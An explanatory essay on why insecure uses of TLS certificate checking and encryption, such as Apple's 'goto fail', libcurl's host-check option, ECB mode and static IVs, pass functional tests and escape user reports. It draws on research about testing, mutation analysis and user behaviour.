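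| Lynx, a text-only browser | Looked for errors only if a function returned a negative number, but an untrusted signer gave 0 | Chain |
| Apache HttpClient 3, a Java library | Used a Java interface that leaves the name check to the caller | Host name |
| Apache Libcloud, a Python library | Compared names with a faulty pattern that accepted oogle.com for google.com | Host name |

The fault in HttpClient spread to many other programs because other libraries used HttpClient to manage their connections, and Amazon and PayPal built some of their own software on those libraries. A programmer working several layers above HttpClient could inherit the missing check without writing any code that dealt with certificates.

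The underlying security libraries mostly worked correctly. Georgiev and colleagues blamed most of the failures on the libraries' interfaces, which expose many low-level settings and report errors inconsistently. For example, the function that Lynx called reported some errors through its return value and others through a separate variable. This explanation fits Chase less well, because Georgiev and colleagues suspected that its programmers had disabled the check temporarily during development and forgotten to restore it. Edge (2012) argued in *Holes discovered in SSL certificate validation*, on the Linux news site LWN, that application developers share the responsibility because trying a few bad certificates is not difficult.

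The study also found software that verified certificates properly, including Google's payment modules for two of the shopping carts. It gives no overall failure rate, so it can't show what share of programs had the problem in 2012. It does show that the problem affected software that handled money and that customers were using successfully. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that in many cases developers had evidently never tested the software with any certificate except the intended server's.

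### When TRUE was not enough

Amazon's payment software for the programming language PHP failed even though its authors had tried to turn verification on. It used libcurl, a popular library for transferring data over the internet, which has a separate option for each of the two main checks. Amazon set them like this:

```
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
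```

The first option controls the chain of trust and accepts true or false. The second controls the host name and took one of three numbers:

- 0 switched the name check off;
- 1 checked that the certificate contained a name, but not that it was the right one;
- 2, the default, checked that the name matched the server.

PHP converts "true" to 1 when a function expects a number. Amazon's second line therefore replaced a safe default with an unsafe value, and deleting the line would have fixed the program. PayPal made the same mistake in April 2012, when it fixed an earlier one by changing both options from false to true.

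A test payment would succeed with either 1 or 2, because the real payment server's certificate contains a name and the name is correct. The two values give different results only when the certificate belongs to somebody else.

Georgiev and colleagues called this interface "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg, libcurl's lead developer, replied on his blog in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012). He objected that the researchers had criticised the library in public without sending him a bug report or a patch. He noted that all their examples were in PHP, so the developers who connect PHP to libcurl could have fixed the problem there. He also defended keeping the option unchanged because it had worked this way for over ten years and existing programs relied on it.

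Stenberg nevertheless changed it within a month. Version 7.28.1, released on November 20, 2012, rejected the value 1 with an error and left the previous setting in place. A user on the project's mailing list worried that careless programmers would ignore the error. Stenberg answered that they would still be safe, because the default of 2 would remain. According to curl's manual, 1 and 2 have had the same effect since version 7.66.0.

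In a later post, *disabling cert checks* (2025), Stenberg argued that the interface had never been the main problem. Long after the change to libcurl, a search for one common way of switching off the chain check still matched about 140,000 GitHub repositories, though he acknowledged that some of these uses were legitimate. This is good evidence that a better interface doesn't stop people from disabling the check on purpose. It doesn't count against the original criticism, which concerned programmers who wanted the check but lost it by asking for it in the wrong way, a problem the change did solve.

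Traefik, a widely used program that passes incoming web requests to the right server, had a similar fault in 2025. One of its components let operators set an option called "proxy-ssl-verify" to "on". Traefik's programming language, Go, has a setting with the opposite meaning, InsecureSkipVerify, which turns verification off when it is true. AISLE's *CVE-2025-66491* describes the line that connected the two, which amounted to this:

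```
InsecureSkipVerify = (proxy_ssl_verify == "on")
```

Because the option's logic was inverted, operators who asked for verification switched it off. The fault lasted about five months, until December 3, 2025. AISLE, which found it, sells security tools, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-66491* (2025), the official record, confirms the inversion. The damage was probably limited because the component was experimental, an attacker needed a position on the network between Traefik and the server behind it, and the same inversion turned verification on for operators who left the option unset.

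Traefik's developers had written an automated test for this option. It set the option to "on" and correctly checked the resulting value of InsecureSkipVerify. But the expected value was true, which repeated the mistake in the code, so the test passed and would have failed if the code had been correct.

### Apple's "goto fail" bug

A program can check a certificate perfectly and still connect to an impostor, because certificates are public and anyone can copy one. The server must also prove that it holds the private key that matches its certificate. In many connections it does this by signing the temporary key that it proposes for the session. In February 2014, Apple released an update for a bug that made its devices accept this step without checking the signature. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explained the bug in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), using source code that Apple had published.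 The important part is below, with line numbers added and some code left out:

```
 1  if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &serverRandom)) != 0)
 2      goto fail;
 3  if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
 4      goto fail;
 5      goto fail;
 6  if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
 7      goto fail;
    ... (code that checks the signature)
 8  fail:
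 9      SSLFreeBuffer(&signedHashes);
10      SSLFreeBuffer(&hashCtx);
11      return err;
```

To check the signature, the program first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that the server should have signed. It then runs as follows:

- **Line 1** adds a random value from the server to the hash and stores the outcome in "err", where 0 means success. Line 2 would jump to the label "fail" if something had gone wrong, but normally the program skips it.
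- **Line 3** adds the details of the temporary key. This also succeeds, so "err" is 0 again and the program skips line 4.
- **Line 5** looks as if it belongs to the condition in line 3. In the C programming language, however, a condition without braces governs only the next statement, and indentation has no effect. Line 5 therefore runs every time and jumps to line 8.
- **Lines 6 and 7**, and the code that checks the signature, never run.
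- **Lines 8 to 11** run after both success and failure, despite the label's name. They free some memory and return "err", which is still 0 from line 3. The rest of the program treats 0 as a valid signature.

The next table compares the result with what the function should have returned.

| Server's signature | Correct result | Result with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0 (accept) | 0 (accept) |
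| Made with the wrong private key | error | 0 (accept) |
| Missing | error | 0 (accept) |

Every properly working server belongs in the first row, where the two results are the same, so people could visit websites, read their mail and use their bank as before.

The three false certificates from the 2012 study would not have exposed this bug. Apple's checks of the chain and the host name still worked, so its software would have rejected all three. An attacker had to present the real server's certificate and sign with a different key, or not sign at all. Langley built a test page that did this with his own site's certificates, and any device that loaded the page had the bug.

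The bug affected most software on iPhones, iPads and Macs that used Apple's security library, although Chrome and Firefox used a different one. The code for TLS 1.2, a newer version of the protocol, did not have the bug, but that gave little protection because, as Langley pointed out, an attacker posing as the server could choose an older version if the device still accepted it.

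## What do tests of intended function leave out that lets these flaws through?

A test gives a program an input, runs it, and applies an oracle to the result. It can miss a misused security mechanism in three ways. The tester may never supply the input that makes the program go wrong. The program's output may leak data while the oracle checks only the decrypted message. Or each run may look right by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares two runs or two copies of the program.

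A program that skips certificate verification fails only when a server presents an invalid certificate. Testers usually connect it to the real server, whose certificate is valid, so the program never has to reject one.

Ordinary input can expose ECB's flaw, because any message with two equal blocks produces a ciphertext with two equal blocks. A round-trip test on such a message produces that ciphertext, but only checks that it decrypts to the original message.

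A static IV in CBC mode leaves no such pattern. A single ciphertext looks random, and the IV stored with it looks like any other 16 bytes until a second message uses the same one. A hardcoded key also looks like any other until someone finds it in a second copy of the program.

| Misuse | What an ordinary test observes | What would show the fault | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped certificate verification | A connection to the real server | The program accepting a false certificate | The revealing input |
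| ECB mode | The original message, correctly decrypted | Equal blocks in the ciphertext | A security check on the output |
| Static IV | The original message, correctly decrypted | Two messages with the same IV | A comparison of two runs |
| Hardcoded key | The original message, correctly decrypted | Two installations with the same key | A comparison of two copies |

Real cases don't always fit one row. No single payroll record contained equal blocks, so ECB's leak appeared only when Ana's record was compared with Ben's. An IV of 16 zero bytes is suspicious even in one run, provided someone inspects it. Zerologon involved a static IV, but exposing the flaw also required an unusual input, the all-zero challenge. An oracle can also check the right value and still give the wrong verdict, as the one in Traefik's test did.

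### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Running more tests seems the natural remedy for a missing input. How well it works depends on how rare the input is. If a fraction *p* of all inputs triggers a flaw, the chance that *n* random tests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that one input in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, triggers the flaw.

| Random tests | Chance of finding the flaw |
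|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% |
| 1 billion | 21% |
| 3 billion | 50% |
| 20 billion | 99% |

An adversary can learn the input by reading the code or the specification, and then needs only one try.

The same flaw would rarely affect ordinary users. A service handling a million random requests a day would trigger it about once in 12 years, which is excellent reliability for most purposes. Schneier (1999), in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, describes the difference with a phrase he credits to the security engineer Ross Anderson. Safety engineers program "Murphy's computer", in which faults occur at random, while security engineers program "Satan's computer", in which an intelligent opponent causes the worst fault at the worst moment.

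In the Zerologon attack, Tervoort's all-zero login succeeded about once in 256 attempts, whereas a random eight-byte proof would be correct about once in 2^64, or 18 billion billion.

Random testing is even less useful for detecting skipped certificate verification, because random bytes almost never form a certificate. But a false certificate is easy to make deliberately, and Georgiev and colleagues needed only three to find the failures in banking and payment software.

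### Faults that no single run can show

Testing more inputs doesn't reveal a static IV, because every input triggers the fault and each run still looks right on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of requirements that, like the requirement that the IV change between runs, apply to sets of runs.

They call one run of a system a trace, meaning the sequence of states the system passes through, and represent the system by the set *T* of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable traces. The system satisfies the property if all its traces are acceptable, written *T* ⊆ *P*. One of their examples is the rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. A tester can check each run against this rule separately, and a single bad run shows that the system violates it.

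A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all of the system's traces together. An example is the rule that the average response time over all runs must not exceed one second. One run can't show whether a system meets this rule, because faster runs may offset a three-second response and slower runs may offset a quick one. Any trace property can be written as a hyperproperty, but the reverse isn't true.

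Many confidentiality rules are of this wider kind. Noninterference, for example, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. To judge one run, a tester must know what the other users would have seen in a run without those actions. Every information-flow rule that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They did not claim that this holds for all such rules, because researchers have not agreed on how to define them.

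Their framework gives a short proof that checking runs one at a time cannot catch a static IV. Count the encryption of one message as a run. Let *R* be the set of runs that a correct program can produce when it draws each IV at random, and let *S* be the runs of a program that is identical except that it always uses the same IV, *v*. The correct program could also happen to draw *v*. Every run of the faulty program is therefore a possible run of the correct one, so *S* ⊆ *R*. If the correct program satisfies some trace property *P*, then

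*S* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *P*,

and the faulty program satisfies *P* as well. Any rule that rejects a run of the faulty program would sometimes reject the correct program too. The same argument covers a hardcoded key, because a program that draws its keys at random could draw that one.

Clarkson and Schneider make the general point with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The values it can output don't depend on the secret. If a programmer narrows the choice so that the system always outputs the secret bit, each output is still one the original could have given, but an observer now learns the secret every time.

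Two runs are enough to expose a static IV. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k*-safety if every violation can be demonstrated with at most *k* partial runs. "No two messages under one key use the same nonce" is 2-safety, and a program that numbers its messages can satisfy it exactly. A program that draws 16-byte IVs at random can't guarantee this, since any two match with probability 1 in 2^128. The requirement then concerns probabilities across independent runs, which *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) calls a probabilistic hyperproperty. The distinction hardly matters to a tester, because a chance match is so unlikely that one repeated IV is overwhelming evidence of a fault.

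Tests can, in principle, detect these faults. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a *k*-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. A test can therefore encrypt two messages and compare the IVs in one line of code. *CRYLOGGER* (2020) describes a tool that similarly runs an app twice, records the keys and IVs, and checks that no value appears in both records.

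Finding the same key in two runs on one phone is weak evidence that the key is hardcoded, because a phone may properly generate a key once, store it, and use it every day. Finding the same key on two phones is much stronger evidence. The rule that different phones should have different keys applies to a group of systems. Clarkson and Schneider discuss such rules, including one that all copies must do the same job but differ internally, and handle them by treating the whole group as one combined system. A developer who tests a single installation has only one member of the group, so they can't compare keys between members.

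### Full coverage of insecure code

Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. The short program below contains all three encryption misuses. It encrypts short texts in ECB mode and longer ones in CBC mode with a static IV, and it uses a hardcoded key for both.

```
 1  KEY = "k7Qz93mLp0Xe2RtB"
 2  IV = zero_bytes(16)
 3  def lock(text):
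 4      if length(text) <= 32:
 5          return "E" + ecb_encrypt(KEY, text)
 6      return "C" + cbc_encrypt(KEY, IV, text)
 7  def unlock(data):
 8      if data[0] == "E":
 9          return ecb_decrypt(KEY, data[1:])
10      return cbc_decrypt(KEY, IV, data[1:])
```

Two round-trip tests are enough to run every line. The first uses a 32-character payroll record and the second a longer letter:

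```
assert unlock(lock(record)) == record
assert unlock(lock(letter)) == letter
```

The test with the record runs lines 5 and 9, and the test with the letter runs lines 6 and 10. Together they take both branches of each "if" and reach 100% coverage, and both pass. The tests run all the faulty lines, but their result doesn't depend on the faults. They would also pass if the programmer replaced the key with a secret one for each installation, gave every message a fresh IV and removed ECB.

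Code coverage can be higher for a program that skips certificate verification than for one that does it properly. A program that never checks a certificate has no checking code for the tests to miss. If the programmer adds proper checks, including code that handles a bad certificate, coverage falls until somebody writes a test that uses a bad certificate.

Coverage would have helped with Apple's "goto fail" bug, however, because a coverage report on the affected function would have marked the skipped signature check as code that never ran. This would have been possible only because Apple's programmers had written the check and then made it unreachable.

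### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a stricter way to judge a set of tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every one. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed.

Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* illustrates this with a function that accepts deposits of at least 1 ether, a unit of cryptocurrency. One test checks that the function accepts 2 ether, and another checks that it refuses a tiny fraction of an ether. The two tests give full coverage, but both still pass when a mutation raises the minimum to 2 ether, because neither uses a value close to the limit.

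Mutation testing can lead auditors to real vulnerabilities. Engineers at Trail of Bits, which sells security audits, were auditing a blockchain protocol called Arkis when they found that they could disable one line without any test failing. The code accepted an amount supplied by the user without verifying it, which could have let an attacker drain funds. The surviving mutant led the engineers to the line, but they had to analyze the code to find the vulnerability.

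Here is how the two round-trip tests fare against some mutants of the ten-line program:

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Line 8: "==" becomes "!=" | Killed | The program decrypts in the wrong mode |
| Line 4: "<=" becomes "<" | Survives | The record goes through CBC and comes back intact |
| Line 1: a different fixed key | Survives | Encryption and decryption both use the new key |
| Line 2: a different fixed IV | Survives | Encryption and decryption both use the new IV |

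The last two surviving mutants are a useful hint that nothing in the tests depends on the key or the IV. The easy way to kill both is to store the expected ciphertext and check that the program reproduces it. This raises the mutation score, but the new test will fail as soon as somebody introduces fresh IVs, so it discourages correcting the misuse.

Mutation testing uses the existing program as its standard. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines a killed mutant as one whose test outputs differ from the original program's. If the original already contains a misuse, mutation testing credits tests for detecting departures from that misuse.

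Another approach is to start with a secure program and see whether mutation makes it insecure. Loise, Devroey and colleagues tried this in *Towards Security-aware Mutation Testing* (2017), using iTrust, a web application for medical records that students at North Carolina State University maintain. They applied the standard changes of PIT, a mutation tool for Java, to 33 of its classes (units of Java code), then counted the vulnerabilities with FindBugs, a program that searches code for known bad patterns. PIT's 5,486 mutants introduced two vulnerabilities, about one per 2,700 mutants. Both would have allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a text field.

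Standard mutations, such as reversing a condition or removing a call, seldom turn secure encryption into encryption that works but is insecure, partly because the same misuse often has to appear in more than one place. If a program names its mode once for encryption and again for decryption, changing only one of them to ECB breaks the round trip, and any test of the round trip will kill the mutant. Both have to change to ECB for the insecure version to pass.

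Loise and colleagues therefore designed 15 changes that introduce security faults, including a switch to ECB and the removal of host name verification. They applied these changes to iTrust and contrasted the resulting 62 mutants with the two vulnerabilities from PIT's standard set. The contrast is somewhat unfair because the 62 are all the mutants from the new changes, while the two are only those FindBugs recognised. FindBugs missed four of the 13 new changes that Loise and colleagues tried it on, including the removal of host name verification, so it could have overlooked similar faults among the standard mutants.

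The results also provide little direct evidence about the four misuses. None of the 15 changes creates a static IV or a hardcoded key. The switch to ECB did not apply anywhere in iTrust, though it produced 20 mutants in two file-sharing programs, and the removal of host name verification did not apply in any of the four projects studied.

Loise and colleagues also did not run the projects' own tests on the mutants, so their figures don't show how many security faults those tests would catch. The study does support the narrower conclusion that, if nearly all mutants contain ordinary faults, a project's tests can achieve a high mutation score while revealing almost nothing about the project's defences against attack.

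Researchers have since made mutants more realistic. *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (2021) presents 19 kinds of change that can recreate 68 of 107 known cryptographic misuses, though it uses them to evaluate code scanners. Language models can now write mutants too. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) reports that these often resemble real vulnerabilities and fail the same tests.

Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, argue against modelling mutants on past flaws, because this favours tests that look for old problems. They doubt that anyone could have predicted "goto fail" from earlier bugs. They prefer a large and varied set of small changes, and they found that 71 of 100 recent published vulnerabilities were linked to such a change. The finding of two vulnerabilities in 5,486 mutants need not contradict this, because that study asked a different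 question. Many real flaws may resemble some small change even if very few small changes create a flaw.

Görz and colleagues used their mutants to assess fuzzers, programs that test software with generated inputs. The best one, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the mutated code locations and detected 28.3% of the mutants it reached, or 8.8% of the total. It missed the other locations because it didn't generate the inputs needed to reach them. The low detection rate among the mutants it reached has much to do with the oracle, the check that decides whether a test has failed. Most of the undetected mutants would still have behaved differently from the original program, but fuzzers mostly watch for crashes and hangs. Those checks would also miss a program that accepts a forged certificate and keeps running normally.

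Mutants can also target a missing comparison. In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write complete test environments for 95 chip designs, and had experts plant ten faults in each design. Because of one fault, a chip that encrypts with AES in counter mode may fail to load the new IV when it receives a key it has used before. The first operation is correct, so the tests must run a second one with the same key and a different IV. Because the tester supplies the IV here, the second ciphertext is wrong, and a functional test can detect the error if it runs that second operation. The most successful agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, met all the benchmark's requirements on 21% of the designs. Qian and colleagues also found that high coverage did not necessarily mean good fault detection.

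Functional tests can catch some security faults without any special design. Loise and colleagues cite 2007 work in which Mouelhi, Le Traon and Baudry evaluated security tests by mutating access-control rules, for example by deleting a rule or changing a user's role. A payroll program's specification will normally state that employees may not edit their own salaries, so refusing such an edit is part of the program's intended function, and an ordinary functional test may well include it. Schneier's claim that "no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw" is therefore too strong. It is closer to the truth for a static IV, because few specifications list "two messages must not share an IV" among a program's functions, and Netlogon's specification required messages to share one.

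## Why do users not report the flaw?

Users complain when software gets in their way. A program that checks certificates sometimes does this by rejecting a valid certificate, which is called a false reject. When it accepts an invalid one, called a false accept, the result looks like success to the user, who has no reason to complain.

| Who answers the connection | Program that checks certificates | Program that accepts everything |
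|---|---|---|
| The right server, with a valid certificate | Works | Works |
| The right server, with an expired or self-signed certificate | Refuses to connect | Works |
| An impostor | Refuses to connect | Works |

Suppose an app makes a million connections a month. A thousand reach a legitimate server whose certificate is expired or self-signed, and one reaches an impostor. While the app checks certificates, a thousand users may complain. If the developer removes the check, the app seems to have improved, because the complaints stop and the user who reaches the impostor notices nothing wrong.

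Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, recorded how real apps behave in the case in the last row of the table. (SSL is the older name for TLS.) They installed 1,009 popular free apps on an iPhone and placed a man-in-the-middle attacker on its network. Of the 697 apps that used encrypted connections, 98 (14%) accepted the attacker's certificate and leaked sensitive information. The other 599 resisted the attack, but only 58 told the user that something was wrong with the certificate. Another 254 showed a misleading message, such as "wrong password" or "no internet connection", and 287 did nothing, froze or crashed.

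About nine in ten of the apps that protected their users therefore looked broken while doing so. Someone who tried a secure app and a vulnerable one on the attacked network would probably have reported the secure one as faulty.

### Why developers switched the check off

In an earlier study of 13,500 popular free Android apps, the same group found 1,074 containing code that accepted any certificate or any host name. Some of these apps may not have been open to attack, but the researchers confirmed the flaw in apps that had between 40 million and 185 million users in total.

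Fahl and colleagues wrote to 78 developers of vulnerable Android and iPhone apps to find out why the apps were vulnerable. Thirty-nine replied and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had switched off the certificate check during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates, then forgot to switch it back on. The missing check didn't interrupt anyone's use of the apps, so nothing reminded the developers after release. Georgiev and colleagues had suspected that the same thing happened with Chase's banking app.

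Other developers had acted on requests from customers. One said that some users wanted to connect to their blogs, which had self-signed certificates. Android had no built-in warning to let those users decide for themselves, so the developer made the app accept every certificate for all users. Another described accepting self-signed certificates as a "fix" for customers who used them on their login servers. We can't tell from fourteen volunteers how often this happens, but in these two cases customer feedback led developers to make their software less secure.

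Developers also got bad advice from each other. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, Fahl and colleagues found people asking how to make a certificate error "go away". Most answers explained how to disable the check and didn't mention the danger. These threads had over 30,000 views. Pinning is a stricter check in which an app trusts only certificates chosen in advance. A search for "pinning" found three threads with fewer than 600 views.

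Two of the five developers who had forgotten to restore the check still saw no problem after the researchers explained it. One had tested the claim by recording the app's traffic with Wireshark, a network analysis tool, and had seen only encrypted data. The data was encrypted, but the test did not include an impostor, so it could not show whether the app would refuse one.

Fahl and colleagues proposed moving the choice of whether to perform the check out of the app's code. They modified Android so that developers could switch it off for one app on their own phones, while the app still performed the check on customers' phones. Developers could then avoid false rejects from their test servers without exposing anyone else.

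### Do people notice missing protection?

Web browsers display signs of a secure connection, such as a padlock beside the address, so researchers can remove them and watch what people do. For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to do tasks on its website. Nineteen played the role of an invented customer, 20 played the same role but were also told that the customer cared about password security, and 28 used their own accounts.

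The researchers made the login page look less secure in three steps. They first removed the padlock and the "https" in the address. Next they removed the customer's personal image, a picture the bank displayed to prove its identity, and put up a notice that the feature was being upgraded. Finally they replaced the page with a browser warning about the site's certificate. The table shows how many people entered their passwords anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out anyone whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

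| Change | Role players | Role players told about security | Own accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| No personal image | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

After each task, the researchers asked participants to describe any difficulties. Nobody mentioned the missing padlock.

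Andrew Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the study exaggerated how often people ignore such signs. Most participants were students working through a list of tasks in a Harvard classroom. They may have wanted to please the researchers, or may have risked their bank details because people in authority seemed to expect it. The study also lost some cautious people. Three refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and Patrick suspected the same worry in five more who said they had forgotten their login details. A reader replied that people often forget passwords, and that disliking being watched doesn't make someone more likely to look for a padlock.

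Some of the study's results support Patrick. People using their own accounts behaved more securely than the role players, and Schechter and colleagues excluded three of them from the last row because they said they had entered their passwords when the recording software showed they hadn't. Counting those three as refusals would lower the figure from 36% to 32%. The padlock result is harder to dismiss, since all 63 people logged in. Patrick himself expected limited success from any safeguard that relies on users noticing a difference.

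Bank of America, which used personal images for authentication, was not troubled by a study that questioned their effectiveness. One of the bank's executives called the images only one part of "a larger security blanket", according to Finextra's *Study questions effectiveness of image authentication*.

In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer had 482 people use an imitation bank from home, most of them for at least five days. Every login page told participants to withhold their password and email the researchers immediately if their personal image was missing. At the final login, an "under maintenance" picture replaced the personal image, and 73% still entered their passwords. A few participants said they would have been more careful with a real account.

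However, many participants did email about the missing image. People can report missing protection if someone has told them exactly what to look for and where to write. Lee and Bauer also describe an experiment at a university's computer science department in which about 60% of users detected a fake login page. Those students earned bonus points for spotting attacks, and the researchers excluded the 26% who hadn't cooperated, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

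*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test. It involved no classroom or payment, so Patrick's concerns about eager participants don't apply. Google hid a Chrome security badge from 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. The badge named the company behind a website after an outside authority had verified it. Over two weeks, people submitted forms at almost the same rate with the badge (43.45%) as without it (43.49%), and the small difference in how often they filled in saved credit card details could easily be chance. But the websites were genuine, so users who noticed the change and carried on may have judged the situation correctly.

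Some people care about a missing padlock once they notice it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 people a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether it seemed trustworthy. When the picture had no padlock, about a quarter mentioned this. Only 17% of that group said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 61% of those who didn't mention it. The survey had prompted everyone to think about security, so fewer would probably notice while shopping. Many also misread the padlock as a sign that the shop itself was safe. Only 11% understood that it meant a secure connection and nothing more. Google cited this finding when it decided to drop the icon from Chrome, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

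All these experiments concern signs that browsers display. Apps usually have no padlock, and as Fahl and colleagues point out, an app's developer can ignore a certificate error without the user knowing. ECB mode, a static IV and a hardcoded key produce no visible sign in browsers or apps. Since few users react when a sign they could have noticed is missing, they are unlikely to report these misuses.

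### Beta testers and buyers

Before releasing a product, companies often give it to beta testers, volunteers who use it and report problems. In a talk published as *Security in the Real World*, Schneier (1999) argued that a thousand random people could test a product for a month and reveal almost nothing about its security. They could say whether it worked and how useful it was, but not whether someone could break it.

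Adding more users doesn't expose the flaw, because each one repeats roughly the same functional test. If a payroll program has a hardcoded key, a thousand beta testers all have copies of the same key. Any two of them could discover the flaw by extracting their keys and comparing them, but they have no reason to do so.

Buyers have the same difficulty. Schneier observed in his 1997 essay that weak cryptography "looks the same on the shelf as strong cryptography". Magazines compared products by their features, and he expected a more secure but more expensive product to do worse in the market.

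Ross Anderson gave an economic explanation in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He drew on the economist George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Here is the argument with invented prices for encryption software:

| Product | Cost to make | Value to a buyer who knows what it is |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | $80 | $100 |
| Insecure | $30 | $40 |

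Both products could sell at a profit if buyers could tell them apart. When they can't, and half the products are secure, a buyer will pay no more than the average value, $70. The secure product costs $80, so its maker loses money and either leaves the market or cuts the security work. Buyers come to expect insecure products and pay at most $40. Nobody can then sell the secure product at a profit, even though it would have produced a larger gain for buyer and seller together ($20 instead of $10).

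This result depends on buyers staying ignorant. Schneier's 1997 essay also predicted that criminals would attack widely used products, that the press would report the attacks, and that products would eventually succeed or fail because of their security. That requires news of a flaw to reach buyers in time to affect what they buy.

### How late the feedback arrives

Developers do learn of flaws through researchers, bug bounties, and attacks. Schneier wrote in 1999 that security was usually tested this way: a company releases a product, then experienced outsiders find the flaws and alert the press. This feedback comes from specialists or criminals who go looking for a weakness, and they may take years to find it.

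PKfail is an extreme case. Many computers have Secure Boot, which checks the software that runs at startup. It ultimately depends on a platform key, which the computer's manufacturer should generate and keep secret. AMI, which supplies startup software to manufacturers, included a test key whose certificate name contained "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace it, but several didn't. In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of products contained untrusted test keys, in software released as early as 2012. The private half of one key had leaked online, and an attacker with it and sufficient access to an affected computer could get around Secure Boot. The computers had started normally for up to 12 years, so their owners had no fault to report. Binarly found the extent of the problem by searching a large collection of startup software from different manufacturers,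 which no single owner could do.

Bug bounties bring in reports, but they don't guarantee a fix. Microsoft rewarded the report about ECB mode in Office 365 within days, but didn't change the default mode until 19 months later.

Three months after warning 78 developers about unchecked certificates, Fahl and colleagues downloaded the apps again and found that 51 developers had not fixed the flaw. Six apps were no longer available, and 21 had a correct check. Nine of those 21 came from developers whom the researchers had helped directly. (The paper reports 73% unfixed because it counts the six missing apps as unfixed; without them in that count, the figure is 65%.) An email from a university is easy to ignore, so a warning from Apple or Google might have worked better. But some developers tried to fix their apps and got it wrong. The maker of a banking app needed two attempts, even with sample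 code from the researchers. Another developer added a host name check but still accepted self-signed certificates, which made the new check useless.

Attacks are harder to ignore, but other companies may not hear about them. Schneier complained in 1997 that banks usually covered up electronic break-ins, so nobody else could learn from them, whereas investigators publish detailed reports on plane crashes. Even when an attack is made public, the report can come years after the flaw. Sitecore's sample machine key had been public for about eight years before CyberScoop reported the attack on it, and during that time websites that had copied the key worked as their owners expected.

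## How common is code that works but is insecure, whether people or AI models write it?

Because functional tests and users rarely reveal these flaws, researchers estimate how common they are by searching the code of thousands of programs. One such search found at least one mistake in 88% of Android apps that used encryption in 2013, although attackers can't exploit every such mistake. Researchers can also run functional and security tests on the same AI-written program. In a large study from October 2026, between 13% and 28% of the programs from each developer's newest flagship model worked but failed a security test.

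### Android apps

The 88% figure comes from Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. Their tool, CryptoLint, takes an app apart without running it and traces where the keys, IVs and settings in its encryption calls come from. It then checks six rules:

| Rule | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't encrypt in ECB mode | Equal blocks give equal ciphertext |
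| 2. Use a random IV in CBC mode | With a constant IV, equal messages give equal ciphertext |
| 3. Don't use a constant key | Anyone with the app can extract the key |
| 4. Don't use a constant salt with passwords | Attackers can prepare their guesses in advance |
| 5. Use at least 1,000 iterations with passwords | Each guess costs an attacker little |
| 6. Don't start the random number generator from a constant | The "random" keys are predictable |

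Rules 4 and 5 apply to programs that turn a password into a key. Such a program should combine the password with a random value, called a salt, and then hash the result many times to slow down guessing.

CryptoLint checked Android apps against six rules for using cryptography, the first three of which prohibit ECB mode, static IVs and hardcoded keys. Of the 11,748 apps that used Android's cryptographic functions, 10,327 broke at least one rule. An app can break all six and still decrypt everything it encrypts. CryptoLint did not check certificate verification.

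Egele and colleagues partly blame Android. A programmer selects a cipher with a string such as "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding", which names the algorithm, the mode and how to pad the last block. Only the algorithm is required, and if the programmer wrote just "AES", Android chose ECB mode. The documentation for CBC mode also didn't mention that the IV should change.

A tool that analyzes code without running it may count calls that the app never makes. CRYLOGGER avoids this problem by recording an app's calls to cryptographic functions while the app runs. It also compares keys and IVs between runs. Its developers used it on 1,780 apps. But it misses any misuse in parts of an app that didn't run during the test.

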